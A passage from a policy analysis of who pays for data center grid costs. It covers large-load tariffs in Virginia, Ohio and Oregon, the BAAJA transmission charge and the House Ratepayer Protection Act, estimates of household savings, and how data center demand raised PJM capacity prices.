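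Separate figures for sales to data centers would help with the problem Burgess describes. If a utility reported 175 million kWh of new sales to data centers, it could hardly ask for a rate based on sales from before the data centers arrived. Consumer advocates could also roughly compare growth in sales to data centers with growth in grid spending.

Sales figures don't show how much power a utility has promised, though. If a data center reserved 400 MW and used 200 MW around the clock for a year, the report would show about 1.75 billion kWh but not the other 200 MW, which the utility may have built lines and substations to supply. Commissions would also need contracted capacity and peak demand, and a utility with a single data center might object that publishing them would reveal details of its customer's business.

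### Using the revenue to cut rates

According to the same fact sheet, states could use data center revenue to cut existing customers' rates. How much a household gains depends on who shares the money. Suppose the utility that saved $18 million sells 10 billion kWh a year, 40 percent of it to households. If the commission spreads the saving over every kilowatt-hour, the typical household saves about $1.55 a month. If the commission gives it all to households, the typical household saves $3.86, and shops and factories get nothing. They would reasonably object that they had paid for the same network.

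If a state does nothing, the result depends on how it already charges customers for transmission. In some states, a separate charge on the bill rises and falls with transmission costs, so the saving would reach customers almost automatically. In others, the cost is part of a base rate that stays fixed until the next rate case, so the utility could keep the saving for a year or more unless the commission ordered it to hold the money for customers.

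### How a large-load tariff works

States can already provide most of what EconoTimes describes through large-load tariffs. A utility has to build equipment before a data center opens, and if the power demand never appears, someone else pays for that equipment. Regulators call this a stranded cost, and the better tariffs deal with it.

The tariff usually starts by putting large users in a separate customer class. Suppose 500 MW of factories and 500 MW of new data centers share a class, and the data centers need new equipment costing $100 million a year. If the commission divides that cost within the class by demand, the factories pay half. With a separate class, the commission can assign the $100 million to the data centers, but the commission still has to decide how to divide the costs that every class helps create.

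Under a minimum payment, the customer pays for a fixed share of the power it reserved, whether or not it uses that power. The contract length determines how many years this lasts. Customers usually get a few years to build up to full demand, during which the minimums are lower, because large data centers install their servers gradually.

An exit fee covers some of the unpaid cost if the customer leaves early, but it may be worthless without collateral. Developers often set up a separate company for each site, and if that company's only asset is an empty building, the utility can win in court and still collect very little.

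The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) describes large-load tariffs as one of several tools against stranded costs. Another is securitization, in which a utility sells low-interest bonds and repays them from a dedicated charge on customers' bills. This makes a stranded cost cheaper to finance, but customers still pay it, so securitization is better suited to managing stranded costs after they arise than to protecting customers from them. The commission also calls data centers a "relatively price-insensitive" group. If so, strict contract terms should drive away few serious projects.

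### A $400 million upgrade with and without a tariff

Suppose a utility spends $400 million on an upgrade for a data center that has reserved 400 MW. At the rates used in the first example, the upgrade costs $48 million in its first year and $750,000 less each year after that. The utility charges the data center $120,000 per megawatt in the first year, which covers the full cost if the forecast is right. (The data center's share of the older network is left out here.)

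The data center then takes only 200 MW. Without a minimum payment, it pays $24 million and other customers pay the remaining $24 million. With a minimum of 85 percent, it pays for 340 MW, or $40.8 million, and other customers pay $7.2 million. Over 12 years, other customers pay about $263 million without the minimum and $79 million with it.

Suppose instead that the data center takes all 400 MW but closes after five years. It has paid $233 million by then, but only $50 million of that went toward paying off the original investment, leaving $350 million on the utility's books. The rest covered the return, taxes and upkeep. In the sixth year the upgrade costs $44.3 million, and without an exit fee, other customers pay all of it.

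With a 12-year contract, the exit fee could equal the minimum payments for the remaining seven years, about $250 million. The utility would use the fee to reduce the unpaid investment from $350 million to $100 million. Other customers would then pay $18.4 million, including upkeep, in the sixth year.

The last column assumes a utility that sells its other customers 20 billion kWh a year, ten times as much as the utility in the first example.

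| What happens | Terms | Other customers pay | Typical household pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the forecast power, first year | None | $24 million | $1.03 a month |
| Half the forecast power, first year | 85 percent minimum | $7.2 million | $0.31 a month |
| Closes after five years, sixth year | None | $44.3 million | $1.90 a month |
| Closes after five years, sixth year | $250 million exit fee, fully secured | $18.4 million | $0.79 a month |

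If the utility holds only $100 million of collateral and the company has nothing else to pay with, other customers pay about $34 million in the sixth year. The size of the collateral therefore matters nearly as much as the size of the fee.

Even with a minimum payment, part of the investment in the example would also go unpaid, because the upgrade lasts 40 years and the contract lasts 12. If the data center meets all its obligations and leaves when the contract ends, $280 million is still unpaid. A fee equal to the unpaid investment, charged whenever the customer leaves, would cover most of the shortfall. Developers would call that excessive, and their objection would be reasonable in areas where another customer would quickly take over the equipment. A commission could address it by refunding part of the fee if the utility finds a replacement.

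### The terms in Virginia, Ohio and Oregon

Oregon's legislature passed the POWER Act in June 2025, and Ohio's commission approved a data center tariff for the utility AEP Ohio in July. In November, Virginia's commission approved a new rate class, GS-5, for Dominion, which serves the world's largest cluster of data centers.

| | Dominion GS-5 | AEP Ohio | Oregon POWER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | All large users, from 25 MW | New data centers above 25 MW | Data centers and crypto miners above 20 MW |
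| Contract length | 14 years | Up to 12 years, including a four-year build-up | At least 10 years |
| Minimum payment | 85 percent of reserved transmission and distribution, 60 percent of generation | 85 percent of reserved capacity | The Act requires one but doesn't fix a percentage |

Dominion sets a lower minimum charge for generation than for wires. A data center that uses half of what it reserved pays 85 percent of the wires charge but only 60 percent of the generation charge, which is ten percentage points more than it would pay without a minimum. The difference makes sense because Dominion can sell spare power through PJM's markets, but has no other buyer for a substation where no one else needs it. Other customers still bear some of the risk that Dominion builds a plant for data centers and power prices then fall. The rate class takes effect in January 2027, so it has no results yet.

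Ohio has the clearest early result. AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centers in central Ohio in 2023, when it faced requests for more than 30,000 MW. Under the tariff, developers must show that they can pay, and they owe a fee if they cancel. After the commission approved it, the utility reported that requests had fallen to about 13,000 MW. The drop is strong evidence that many of the requests were speculative or duplicated requests made elsewhere, but weaker evidence about household bills. A utility that plans for 13,000 MW should build less than one that plans for 30,000 MW, but nobody knows how much of the larger figure AEP Ohio would have built for. The tariff also covers only wires, because AEP Ohio's customers can buy their power from other companies.

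Oregon's Act applies only to investor-owned utilities. A cooperative serves Amazon's data centers in the northeast of the state, and a publicly owned utility serves Google's in The Dalles, so the Act does not cover some of the state's largest sites. The other customers of these two utilities depend on local boards to negotiate good contracts with the data center companies.

A state law can also prove weaker than it looks once utilities start applying it. *New state law to protect consumers from data center costs* (Payne, 2026) reported that in August, one of the country's largest energy companies was already testing how closely Florida regulators would apply a new data center cost law that advocates had called "historic."

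### The House's Ratepayer Protection Act

On September 16, 2026, while BAAJA was still a new bill in the Senate, the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340) 417 to 3. Portuondo and Davidson called it the first major bill on the costs of the data center boom to advance through Congress (*House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*, 2026).

One reason for the lopsided vote is that the bill does not force anyone to pay. It would amend Section 111(d) of the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, according to Quartz (2026). That section lists federal standards that state commissions must consider. An April draft of the House of Representatives' *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) describes the new standard as concerning recovery of the "full, incremental costs" of upgrades for large customers. A commission could consider the standard and reject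 it, and a state with a comparable policy might not have to consider it at all, according to E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*.

Under the 1978 law, a commission that considers a standard must give public notice, hold a hearing and explain its decision publicly in writing. The Supreme Court narrowly upheld this arrangement in 1982. Consumer groups get a formal chance to make their case, but states have often declined standards on the list. Food & Water Watch and Representative Paul Tonko both wanted Congress to go further.

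Many states already had large-load tariffs, as Representative Bob Latta of Ohio, who supported the bill, pointed out in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce*. Howland (2026) reports in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* that the research firm ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" a change already under way.

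The House bill covers more kinds of cost than BAAJA's federal charge, but it applies to fewer sites because its threshold is 100 MW. If BAAJA's floor binds utilities everywhere, the House bill adds very little. If the floor is optional, the bill would still be useful, because a state could ignore the floor but would have to hold a proceeding on the House standard.

Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced a Senate version of the bill, S. 5028, but no Senate vote had been reported by December 5. Both versions expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. A quick vote seems unlikely, because senators who have just voted for BAAJA can say they have dealt with the issue. The new Congress could reintroduce the same text, and would have more reason to if states ignore the floor.

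### The White House pledge

President Trump's administration announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge on March 4, 2026, according to the Congressional Record (2026). Two Republican senators, Rick Scott of Florida and Roger Marshall of Kansas, introduced a resolution about it three weeks later, but that kind of resolution has no legal force. Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands* reported that Representative Gabe Evans, the Colorado Republican who sponsored the House bill, said the bill "codifies" the pledge. That overstates the bill, which would only require states to consider charging the companies, although the companies had promised to pay.

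The pledge covers upgrades to local transmission networks, according to Peskoe, who complained that utilities were thwarting it. The pledge can fail even if the companies are sincere, because a utility generally has to charge the rates its regulators have approved. If the approved rate spreads the cost of an upgrade over all customers, a data center that pays its bill in full covers only part of that cost. It could offer the utility extra money for construction, but it has little reason to do so if its rivals pay the ordinary rate.

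If FERC writes a strong rule, BAAJA makes the pledge mostly redundant for transmission. The pledge could still help where the federal charge may not apply, such as the territory of a rural cooperative or a city utility, and with local distribution lines everywhere. A commission or utility board negotiating with a signatory can ask it to put the promise into a contract, with a minimum payment and collateral, and a company that refuses would have to explain publicly why it signed the pledge.

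## How much money could move to other customers

In the main published estimate of what BAAJA's transmission charge would raise, Goggin and colleagues at Grid Strategies calculated that data centers could pay $55 billion, $35 billion more than they might pay under current policy. The totals cover roughly the next decade, according to Senator Heinrich's office, which Edwards cited, so data centers could pay about $5.5 billion a year instead of $2 billion. Americans spend more than $500 billion a year on electricity.

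Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that funds policy research, supported the work. The $55 billion includes only the change in federal transmission pricing. Any money that states collect under the Ratepayer Protection Floor would be additional.

Goggin and colleagues based their $35 billion estimate on the bill as introduced in September. They published it on November 2, 17 days before the Senate vote, and it hasn't been recalculated for the enacted text. Press accounts of the signed law don't show whether the pricing formula, the 20-megawatt threshold or the list of covered utilities stayed the same, and a difference in any of these could change the total by billions of dollars.

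### What the $55 billion implies

The announcement gives the two totals without the demand forecast or upgrade costs behind them, but some of this can be worked out backward. If the law uses "and" pricing, a short formula gives the extra money that data centers pay compared with averaging:

extra payment = cost of the upgrades × other customers' share of total demand

In the 500 MW example, that is $96 million × (10,000 ÷ 10,500), or about $91 million a year, which matches the earlier table apart from rounding. The formula leaves out the cost of the old network because the data center pays its share of that cost under either method. The $91 million is the other customers' share of the new equipment, which they stop paying.

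On most forecasts for the next few years, other customers would still account for at least 90 percent of national demand. At that share, an extra $35 billion implies upgrade charges of about $36 billion to $39 billion over the decade. The remaining $16 billion to $19 billion of the $55 billion would go toward the old lines.

Those figures look rather low. An average of $3.6 billion a year would pay for about $30 billion of equipment at the 12 percent rate used earlier. PJM alone approved $22.3 billion of transmission projects in the three planning rounds that Maryland is disputing, though not all of that was for data centers.

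The $20 billion baseline looks low too. Kircher and Cha put transmission at 15 percent of retail bills, or about 2 cents per kWh on average. Smith and colleagues expect data centers to use 457 billion kWh more in 2030 than in 2024. At the average rate, data centers would pay $9 billion for transmission of that extra power in 2030 alone. They pay less than the average because they use the lines steadily, but even at half the rate they would pay more than $4 billion that year, twice the baseline's yearly average.

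So Goggin and colleagues probably assumed slower growth than the government laboratory did, or counted only some data centers, such as those that connect after the new rates begin. In either case, the actual transfer could exceed $35 billion.

### From $35 billion to one household

According to federal statistics, residential customers hold roughly 145 million electricity accounts. They buy about 37 percent of the electricity sold. A total of $35 billion spread evenly over ten years is $3.5 billion a year.

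| Who gets the $3.5 billion | Total for households | Per household, yearly | Per household, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households get all of it | $3.5 billion | $24.14 | $2.01 |
| Households get their share of electricity sales | $1.3 billion | $8.93 | $0.74 |

A second calculation gives nearly the same answer for the lower row. Dividing $3.5 billion by the 4,195 billion kWh that Americans used in 2025 gives less than a tenth of a cent per kWh, or $8.59 a year for a home using 10,300 kWh.

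Assuming that households get all the money is less realistic than assuming they get a share equal to their share of electricity sales. But the sales-based share is probably a little too low, because regulators often divide transmission costs by peak demand instead. If households received half the money, each would save about $12 a year. Excluding data centers from the sharing also raises savings slightly, because the money is spread over fewer kilowatt-hours.

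The two savings in the table are 1.4 percent and 0.5 percent of the household's $145.92 monthly bill in the first example.

About half of the $35 billion saving is an increase that other customers avoid, rather than a cut in their bills. The $35 billion is the difference between two futures that both include the data centers. Compared with a future without them, other customers gain only the $16 billion to $19 billion that data centers pay toward the old lines. A family that saves $24 a year by this measure could see its transmission charge fall by about $12, or rise if the utility is also replacing old towers.

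The money also wouldn't arrive evenly, because data centers connect gradually. If the extra payments grew by the same amount each year, they would start at about $640 million and reach $6.4 billion in the tenth year. If that money were divided in proportion to electricity sales, a household would save $1.62 in the first year and $16.24 in the tenth.

### Why a national average misleads

Each utility or region will credit only the part of the $3.5 billion that its own data centers pay, so a household's saving depends mostly on where it lives. Suppose one region has a fifth of the country's households and collects half the money. If all of it goes to households, those in the region save about $60 a year and everyone else saves $15. If households get money only in proportion to their share of electricity sales, the savings are $22 and less than $6.

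Some households could get nothing, because the federal charge may not cover their utility or because their region has no large data centers.

The costs vary just as much. In *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*, Roberts (2026) interviewed Long Lam and Natalie Northrup of the Brattle Group, a consultancy, who found that a large new customer can cut other customers' rates by up to 6 percent or raise them by up to 9 percent. On the $145.92 bill, that ranges from $8.76 a month less to $13.13 more. Either figure is several times the average saving from BAAJA's charge. Lam and Northrup think regulators control most of the difference, through tools such as minimum bills.

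Connecting data centers to PJM's network in a single year cost customers in seven states more than $4.3 billion, according to a Union of Concerned Scientists analysis described in Maize's *Do data centers shift costs to normal utility customers?* That figure isn't directly comparable to the $3.5 billion a year that the new charge might move across the whole country, because it appears to be the price of the equipment, not a yearly charge. If customers paid 12 percent of that price in the first year, their bills would rise by about $516 million in total. That is still a lot for seven states to pay for one year's connections, and it is the kind of cost the new charge is meant to move.

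### Changing one assumption at a time

The table varies one input at a time and holds the others constant. All rows except the last use "and" pricing, and the rows on delay assume that payments grow steadily over the decade.

| Assumption | Extra money over ten years | Yearly saving if households get it all | Yearly saving by share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid Strategies estimate | $35 billion | $24 | $9 |
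| Half the data center growth | $17.5 billion | $12 | $4 |
| Upgrades cost a quarter less | $26 billion | $18 | $7 |
| Rule delayed two years, then covers every large data center | $33 billion | $23 | $8 |
| Rule delayed two years, and sites already connected stay exempt | $23 billion | $16 | $6 |
| Data centers pay the higher of the two costs, not both | $16–19 billion | $11–13 | $4–5 |

Growth could quite possibly be half as large as projected. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) projected that US electricity use would grow by 5.7 percent a year from 2025 to 2030, or 32 percent in total. The Energy Information Administration forecast growth of only 1.8 percent for 2026, and five years at that pace would add up to 9 percent. Forecasters also disagree about how much of the growth comes from data centers. Smith and colleagues put it at a third through 2030, while *The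 Impact of Permitting Reform on State-level Residential Electricity Prices and Bills* (2026), by Kolus, Gaffney and colleagues at the research firm Rhodium Group, puts it at 61 to 70 percent through 2035.

A smaller saving can leave households just as well off. If data centers grow half as fast and utilities build half as much for them, there is half as much cost to keep off other people's bills. Likewise, a household that avoids $18 in costs instead of $24 because transformers got cheaper hasn't lost anything.

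Other customers would lose money if utilities built for the full forecast and only half the data centers arrived. Without minimum payments, data centers would pay about $27.5 billion toward upgrades costing $36 billion to $39 billion, leaving other customers roughly $10 billion worse off over the decade than if no data centers had come.

Delaying the rule would cost other customers money, and how much depends on whether sites that connect during the delay have to start paying once it takes effect, which FERC may have to decide. If data centers are still arriving, the first two years bring in little money, so a two-year delay costs other customers only about $2 billion, provided that every large site starts paying in the third year. If sites that connected during the delay keep their old rates for good, the loss is $12 billion. Consumer advocates should probably care more about which sites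 the rule covers than about whether FERC finishes it in 2028 or 2029. A long delay with a permanent exemption would also give developers a strong reason to connect before the rule takes effect.

The exemption for communications companies that the Senate passed on December 3 would halve the extra money, to $17.5 billion, if it removed half the covered data centers. Unlike with slower growth, the exempt sites would still need their upgrades, and other customers would still help pay for them.

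### The case that households gain little

On November 12, a week before the Senate vote, professors J. Mijin Cha (environmental studies, University of California, Santa Cruz) and Kevin Kircher (Purdue University) urged congressional staff not to expect much from the bill's data center provisions. *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits* (Cha and Kircher, 2026) says the bill would speed up data center construction with "little or no affordability benefit." They set out the argument in a post the same day.

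Kircher and Cha note that the law doesn't mention gas bills. The rest of their argument is that FERC can regulate only a small part of an electricity bill. Section 2107(a) of the bill set clear steps and deadlines for FERC, but only for transmission costs, which are 15 percent of the average retail electricity bill. For the other 85 percent, they wrote, Section 2107(b) mostly outlined voluntary steps for states. They expect many states to do little, because utilities have a lot of influence over their regulators and earn a return on whatever they build.

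The 15 percent figure is sound as a national average, and it suggests that the charge won't greatly change the average household's bill. But some households could save more than the average. The 20 MW data center in the first example added $3 a month to a household's bill, and preventing that increase would save the household more than the national average.

Their reading of Section 2107(b) matters more because it makes the case that the Ratepayer Protection Floor is optional look stronger. If the Floor is optional, BAAJA guarantees households protection only from the transmission costs that data centers cause.

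Kircher and Cha also warned that charging data centers more could push them off the grid and onto their own gas turbines, which pollute more. In the 500 MW example, "and" pricing adds $92 million a year, or 2.1 cents per kWh if the site runs constantly, which is enough to make some developers consider a private gas plant. But a company spending billions of dollars on servers will usually care more about how soon it gets power, and New Mexico's regulators thought data centers were fairly insensitive to price. If the 500 MW site did leave, other customers would lose its $48 million contribution to the old lines, but not the full $92 million, because nobody would have to build the upgrade.

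According to Kircher and Cha, studies by Rhodium Group and Resources for the Future, a research institute, forecast that households would save $3 to $6 a month, and not for years. They thought people wouldn't be able to tell savings of that size from the effects of ordinary changes in the weather or inflation, and the example household's bill supports this. Inflation of 3 percent would add about $53 to its yearly bill, more than twice the $24 it would save if households got all of the data center money.

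Even $3 to $6 a month overstates what the data center rules would save households, because those studies cover much more of the law. In the Rhodium study, *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA*, King, Bower and colleagues (2026) projected that household bills would be $50 to $78 a year lower in 2040. Much of that saving comes from easier permitting, which lets cheap power plants connect and lets power lines between regions be built at nearly three times the recent rate.

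### The supporters' best reply

Rhodium's new figures, published the same day as the memo, are the best numerical answer to it. Kolus and colleagues modeled the 48 contiguous states and found that BAAJA would cut the average household's electricity bill by $41 to $66 in 2035, or 2 to 3 percent. Bills would fall in at least 46 states. Households together would save $36 billion to $56 billion through 2035. The researchers called these results conservative because the model left out parts of the bill that would probably also lower prices.

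Those savings are real money, but most of them probably don't come from the data center charge. Kolus and colleagues ran the model once with only the provisions for building transmission lines and found savings of $13 to $48 a year. They then added cheaper gas pipelines, secure permits for wind farms and protection from data center costs, all together. Their results for Colorado show how much these additions matter in each of three scenarios for technology and fuel prices:

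| Colorado household's saving in 2035 | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission construction only | $59 | $11 | $16 |
| All the provisions they modeled | $87 | $33 | $43 |
| Difference | $28 | $22 | $27 |

The data center protections can account for only part of the $22 to $28 a year saved in Colorado, because cheaper gas and additional wind power also lowered bills there. That range includes the $24 national figure, which assumed that households got all the money.

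The model also assumes that data centers stop shifting costs to other customers, including the cost of new generating capacity. King and colleagues said the September bill "explicitly prohibits" charging other customers for data center costs. Kircher and Cha read the same bill as leaving most of that to the states. The two groups disagree about what Section 2107(b) requires, so a better model of the power grid can't resolve the dispute. If Kircher and Cha are right, Rhodium's figures overstate the effect of the data center rules in any state that chooses not to act.

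Some supporters make the affordability case mainly on other grounds, as the title of Evergreen Action's *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026) suggests. Their strongest argument for the data center rules alone is that the average saving is the wrong test. A rule that saves most families a dollar or two a month may save a family in Northern Virginia or central Ohio much more, and the saving should grow as data centers do. But Cha and Kircher were answering a claim about affordability in general, and on that they seem to be right, because the charge won't save enough to let a household pay an electricity bill it can't pay today.

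### The White House's $366

The White House's *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026) promoted the whole law as a way to lower costs, and the administration has reportedly claimed savings of $366 per person. That figure and the $35 billion aren't directly comparable because they don't both describe the data center charge.

The White House's figure of $366 per person is also far larger than anything the charge could produce. Divided among about 342 million Americans, $3.5 billion is roughly $10 per person a year. If the $366 is a yearly saving, a household of 2.5 people would save about $915, more than half of the example household's electricity bill. If it is a total over many years, it is still more than twice the $105 to $164 per person that Kolus and colleagues found the law's main energy provisions would save through 2035. The White House must be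 counting benefits well beyond household electricity, or using much more optimistic assumptions than Rhodium did.

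## Whether paying for upgrades protects other customers

Every estimate of what the transmission charge could save a household leaves out whatever data centers do to the rest of the bill. The case that the charge protects other customers goes roughly like this:

1. Large data centers cause grid costs that regulators can identify.
2. The new charge recovers those costs from the data centers.
3. The money reaches other customers.
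4. Data centers don't raise other customers' bills by a larger amount in some other way.

If all of this is true, other customers end up at least as well off as if the data centers had never come. FERC and the states can do a lot to identify costs, collect them and pass the money on. The weakest assumption is that data centers don't impose a larger cost on other customers in some other way. That is probably already false in PJM, where data centers have pushed up the price of having enough power plants.

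### Costs that are hard to pin on one customer

In *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (Energy Institute Blog, 2026), Berkeley economist Severin Borenstein agrees that regulators should protect existing customers but argues that "pay your own way" is harder to apply than it sounds. The rule works for a data center in a remote corner of the grid where nobody else will ever use or produce power. Elsewhere, a bigger substation may also serve other customers nearby, now or later.

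Borenstein also points out that using a line's spare capacity has an opportunity cost, because other customers will want that capacity as their own demand grows. Suppose a line has 100 MW to spare and the town's demand grows by 10 MW a year. The utility will need a $100 million upgrade in ten years. If a data center takes 80 MW, its connection study will show no upgrade, but the town will need one in two years. Having the upgrade eight years early costs about $91 million at the rates in the first example, and a charge based only on the data center's own upgrades recovers none of it.

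"And" pricing wouldn't recover it either, unless planners forecast the town's needs with and without the data center.

Grid operators usually spread shared costs over all customers, often through a standard charge per megawatt-hour, because it is hard to tell who caused which cost. An essay in American Affairs suggests that data centers instead compete for grid access in an "open season" and pay what access is worth to them, as long as that covers at least the incremental cost. Nobody would have to trace costs above that minimum to particular customers. But a utility could raise the bids by limiting grid capacity, so regulators would have to watch it closely. Published accounts of BAAJA describe a charge based on cost, which leaves FERC to work out how much of the cost each customer caused.

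### Collecting from customers who may never arrive

A charge on data centers raises money only from those that connect, but utilities build partly on forecasts. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe 2025), a study from Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, gives some idea of how loose those forecasts can be. Oncor, a Texas utility, announced 82,000 MW of potential data center demand, equal to peak demand across the entire Texas market in 2024. The study notes that optimistic forecasts help utilities attract investors.

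If some of the expected data centers never arrive, other customers cover the shortfall. Tariff terms that protect against stranded costs help, but they apply only to companies that have signed a contract.

In an October filing at FERC, the Energy Department said that continuously tracking whether a project opens, shrinks or is dropped could help assign the cost of new generation to the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). The same tracking would help with power lines. It would also let a utility delay an upgrade before spending money on it, which is more useful than disputing the bill afterward.

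### How the money can fail to reach households

Martin and Peskoe reviewed nearly 50 state proceedings on data center rates and were skeptical of utilities' claims that other customers don't pay data center costs. They describe several ways these costs can shift to those customers.

One is the special contract, a private deal between a utility and a large customer. Utilities often ask the state commission to keep the terms confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the price covers the cost. A federal transmission charge fixes only one part of that price. Suppose FERC makes the 500 MW data center pay $144 million a year, and the utility cuts its price for generation and local wires by $40 million to win the customer. The data center still pays the federal charge in full, but if the utility recovers the $40 million from everyone else, they lose most of the $48 million they gained from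 "and" pricing.

Commissions are supposed to stop this, but they rely mainly on the utility's own records. Martin and Peskoe cite a FERC audit that found FirstEnergy, which owns utilities in several states, had mislabeled lobbying expenses tied to political corruption as legitimate costs. The expenses had gone undetected in ordinary rate cases. Commissioners also face political pressure to approve big investments, and technology companies have repeatedly told them that they could invest elsewhere if rates are unfavorable.

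Households can also end up paying more because federal and state regulators divide transmission costs by different methods. Suppose a regional operator bills a utility based on the utility's share of peak demand, and the state assigns half of that bill to households, using percentages from an old rate case. If a new data center raises the bill from $100 million to $125 million, the households' half rises from $50 million to $62.5 million, even though they use no more power. BAAJA should make this increase easier to notice because FERC would calculate the data center's part separately, but state regulators would still have to change their percentages.

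A data center can also lower its share of network costs by drawing less power from the grid when demand peaks. Suppose regulators divide $100 million of those costs in proportion to demand in the single busiest hour. A data center drawing 100 MW would pay $10 million, and other customers drawing 900 MW would pay $90 million. If the data center runs its own generators for that hour and takes only 20 MW from the grid, it pays $2.2 million and everyone else pays $97.8 million, although the network costs the same. FERC could prevent this by basing the new charge on contracted capacity, with a discount only if the data center commits to cutting its use whenever the grid needs it.

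Martin and Peskoe, writing in March 2025, show how costs can shift but didn't measure how much money has moved. States have since tightened their rules. In *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, a study from the consultancy E3, Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026) counted at least 38 new large-load tariffs since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 and 2026. A published tariff is much easier to check than a secret contract. So this part of the argument depends on the state, and is becoming more plausible.

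### Paying for your own power can still raise everyone's price

A data center can pay for every grid upgrade it needs and all the electricity it uses, and still make its neighbors' electricity more expensive. Extra demand makes the grid operator run power plants that are more expensive to operate, which raises the wholesale price of energy. In regions with a capacity market, it also raises the price of ensuring there are enough plants.

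PJM buys this assurance, called capacity, in an auction normally held about three years ahead. Power plant owners offer to have their plants available when the system needs them. PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough to meet its forecast, and the last offer accepted sets the price for all of them.

Imagine a small region that needs 1,000 MW of capacity (ignoring the safety margin that a real operator would add). Its plants make these offers:

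- 700 MW at $10,000 per megawatt a year
- 300 MW at $30,000
- 100 MW at $90,000

The region needs the first two groups, so the price is $30,000 per megawatt and customers pay $30 million for 1,000 MW. When a 100 MW data center arrives, the region also needs the expensive plant, and the price for every megawatt rises to $90,000. The data center pays $9 million for its own capacity, but the other customers now pay $90 million for the same 1,000 MW, three times as much as before.

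Those prices are plausible. PJM's auction price has risen in recent years from $28.92 to $325 per megawatt-day, or from about $10,600 to $118,600 per megawatt per year, according to a New Jersey regulator's study, *An Investigation of PJMs Capacity Market* (2026).

The transmission charge can't make up the difference. If the small region's network costs $100,000 per megawatt, as in the earlier example, "and" pricing gives the other customers about $9 million a year toward the old lines, but they still lose $60 million on capacity. To leave them no worse off on capacity alone, the data center would have to pay $69 million instead of $9 million, or about 7.9 cents for every kWh it used.

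What a data center does about its own supply makes a big difference, though:

| What the data center does | Capacity price per MW | Other customers pay |
|---|---|---|
| Never comes | $30,000 | $30 million |
| Buys capacity in the auction | $90,000 | $90 million |
| Signs a contract with 100 MW of the cheap existing plants | $90,000 | $90 million |
| Brings a new 100 MW plant | $30,000 | $30 million |
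| Agrees to shut down when capacity is short | $30,000 | $30 million |

The contract with existing plants does not protect other customers, because it takes cheap capacity away from them. Borenstein makes the same point about energy, arguing that requiring data centers to cover their own electricity costs leaves supply just as tight relative to demand. Food & Water Watch also argues that "bring your own power" fails to address rising costs (Shelton-Thomas and DiFelice, 2026, *“Bring Your Own Power” Schemes Won’t Fix Data Centers*). That is right about the contract in the table, but too broad for a new plant that opens on time. If the new plant opens two years after the data center, other customers pay an extra $120 million in the meantime.

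Borenstein finds the idea of data centers bringing new capacity promising but complicated. Even a well-timed plant, if it runs only in the busiest hours, could hold down the capacity price without limiting energy price increases the rest of the year, though Borenstein expects those increases to be small in most hours.

There is a reasonable argument for not charging data centers for these price effects. Of the $69 million increase in the small region, only $9 million goes to the additional plant the region needs. The other $60 million goes to the owners of existing plants. Borenstein notes that governments don't usually make a new buyer compensate others for this kind of transfer. Nobody has seriously proposed charging gas exporters for raising Americans' heating bills, and drivers of electric cars don't have to compensate their neighbors for raising electricity prices. High prices are also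 useful because they encourage companies to build plants.

That is a good reason to hesitate before saying data centers should pay for the price increase, but the increase is just as large for households. Whitehouse said the bill would pass no costs to consumers, which a family paying three times as much for capacity would find hard to believe.

The problem is also much smaller where one utility owns its power plants and charges customers the plants' average cost. A new data center there raises other customers' bills if the new plants cost more per unit of power than the old ones and the commission spreads the extra cost across all customers, but it doesn't raise the price of power from every old plant.

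### What PJM's market monitor has found

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much data centers add to capacity auction costs by recalculating the auctions without data center demand. It attributed $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total (38 percent) in the summer 2026 auction to data centers, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Over the last four auctions, it attributed $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion (46 percent) to them.

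Grid Strategies expects BAAJA's transmission charge to shift $35 billion in costs nationwide over a decade. Data centers added nearly that much to four years of capacity charges in one region.

These auctions set prices for future years, so only part of the money has reached bills. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) gives the total wholesale cost of power in PJM from January through July:

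| Part of the wholesale cost, per MWh | 2025 | 2026 | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $51.51 | $75.47 | 65% |
| Capacity | $8.11 | $19.34 | 30% |
| Transmission | $18.24 | $19.38 | 3% |
| Other | $1.71 | $2.34 | 2% |
| Total | $79.57 | $116.53 | 100% |

Transmission, the part that BAAJA's charge covers, accounts for 3 percent of the increase.

The monitor attributed $10.48 per megawatt-hour of the 2026 total to data centers, all of it in capacity costs. That is 9 percent of the total and more than half of the capacity cost, or about $5.1 billion in seven months. If the cost were spread evenly across all electricity use, a household using 10,300 kWh a year would pay about $108 of it annually. The transmission charge could save the average household at most $24 a year, and only if households received all of the money.

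The $108 is probably too high, because the monitor's total includes what data centers pay for their own capacity, which in the small region was $9 million of the $69 million. Some utilities also own plants or have long contracts, so they don't buy all their capacity at the auction price. PJM made this point about the $16.4 billion, according to Power Magazine. The auction also doesn't set how much each group of customers pays. That depends on utilities and state commissions, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs*.

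Other factors lower the estimate. The 9 percent figure excludes any effect data centers had on energy and transmission prices, according to *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026). A price cap also held down some of the auction results. The monitor estimated that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion in two auctions, Utility Dive reported.

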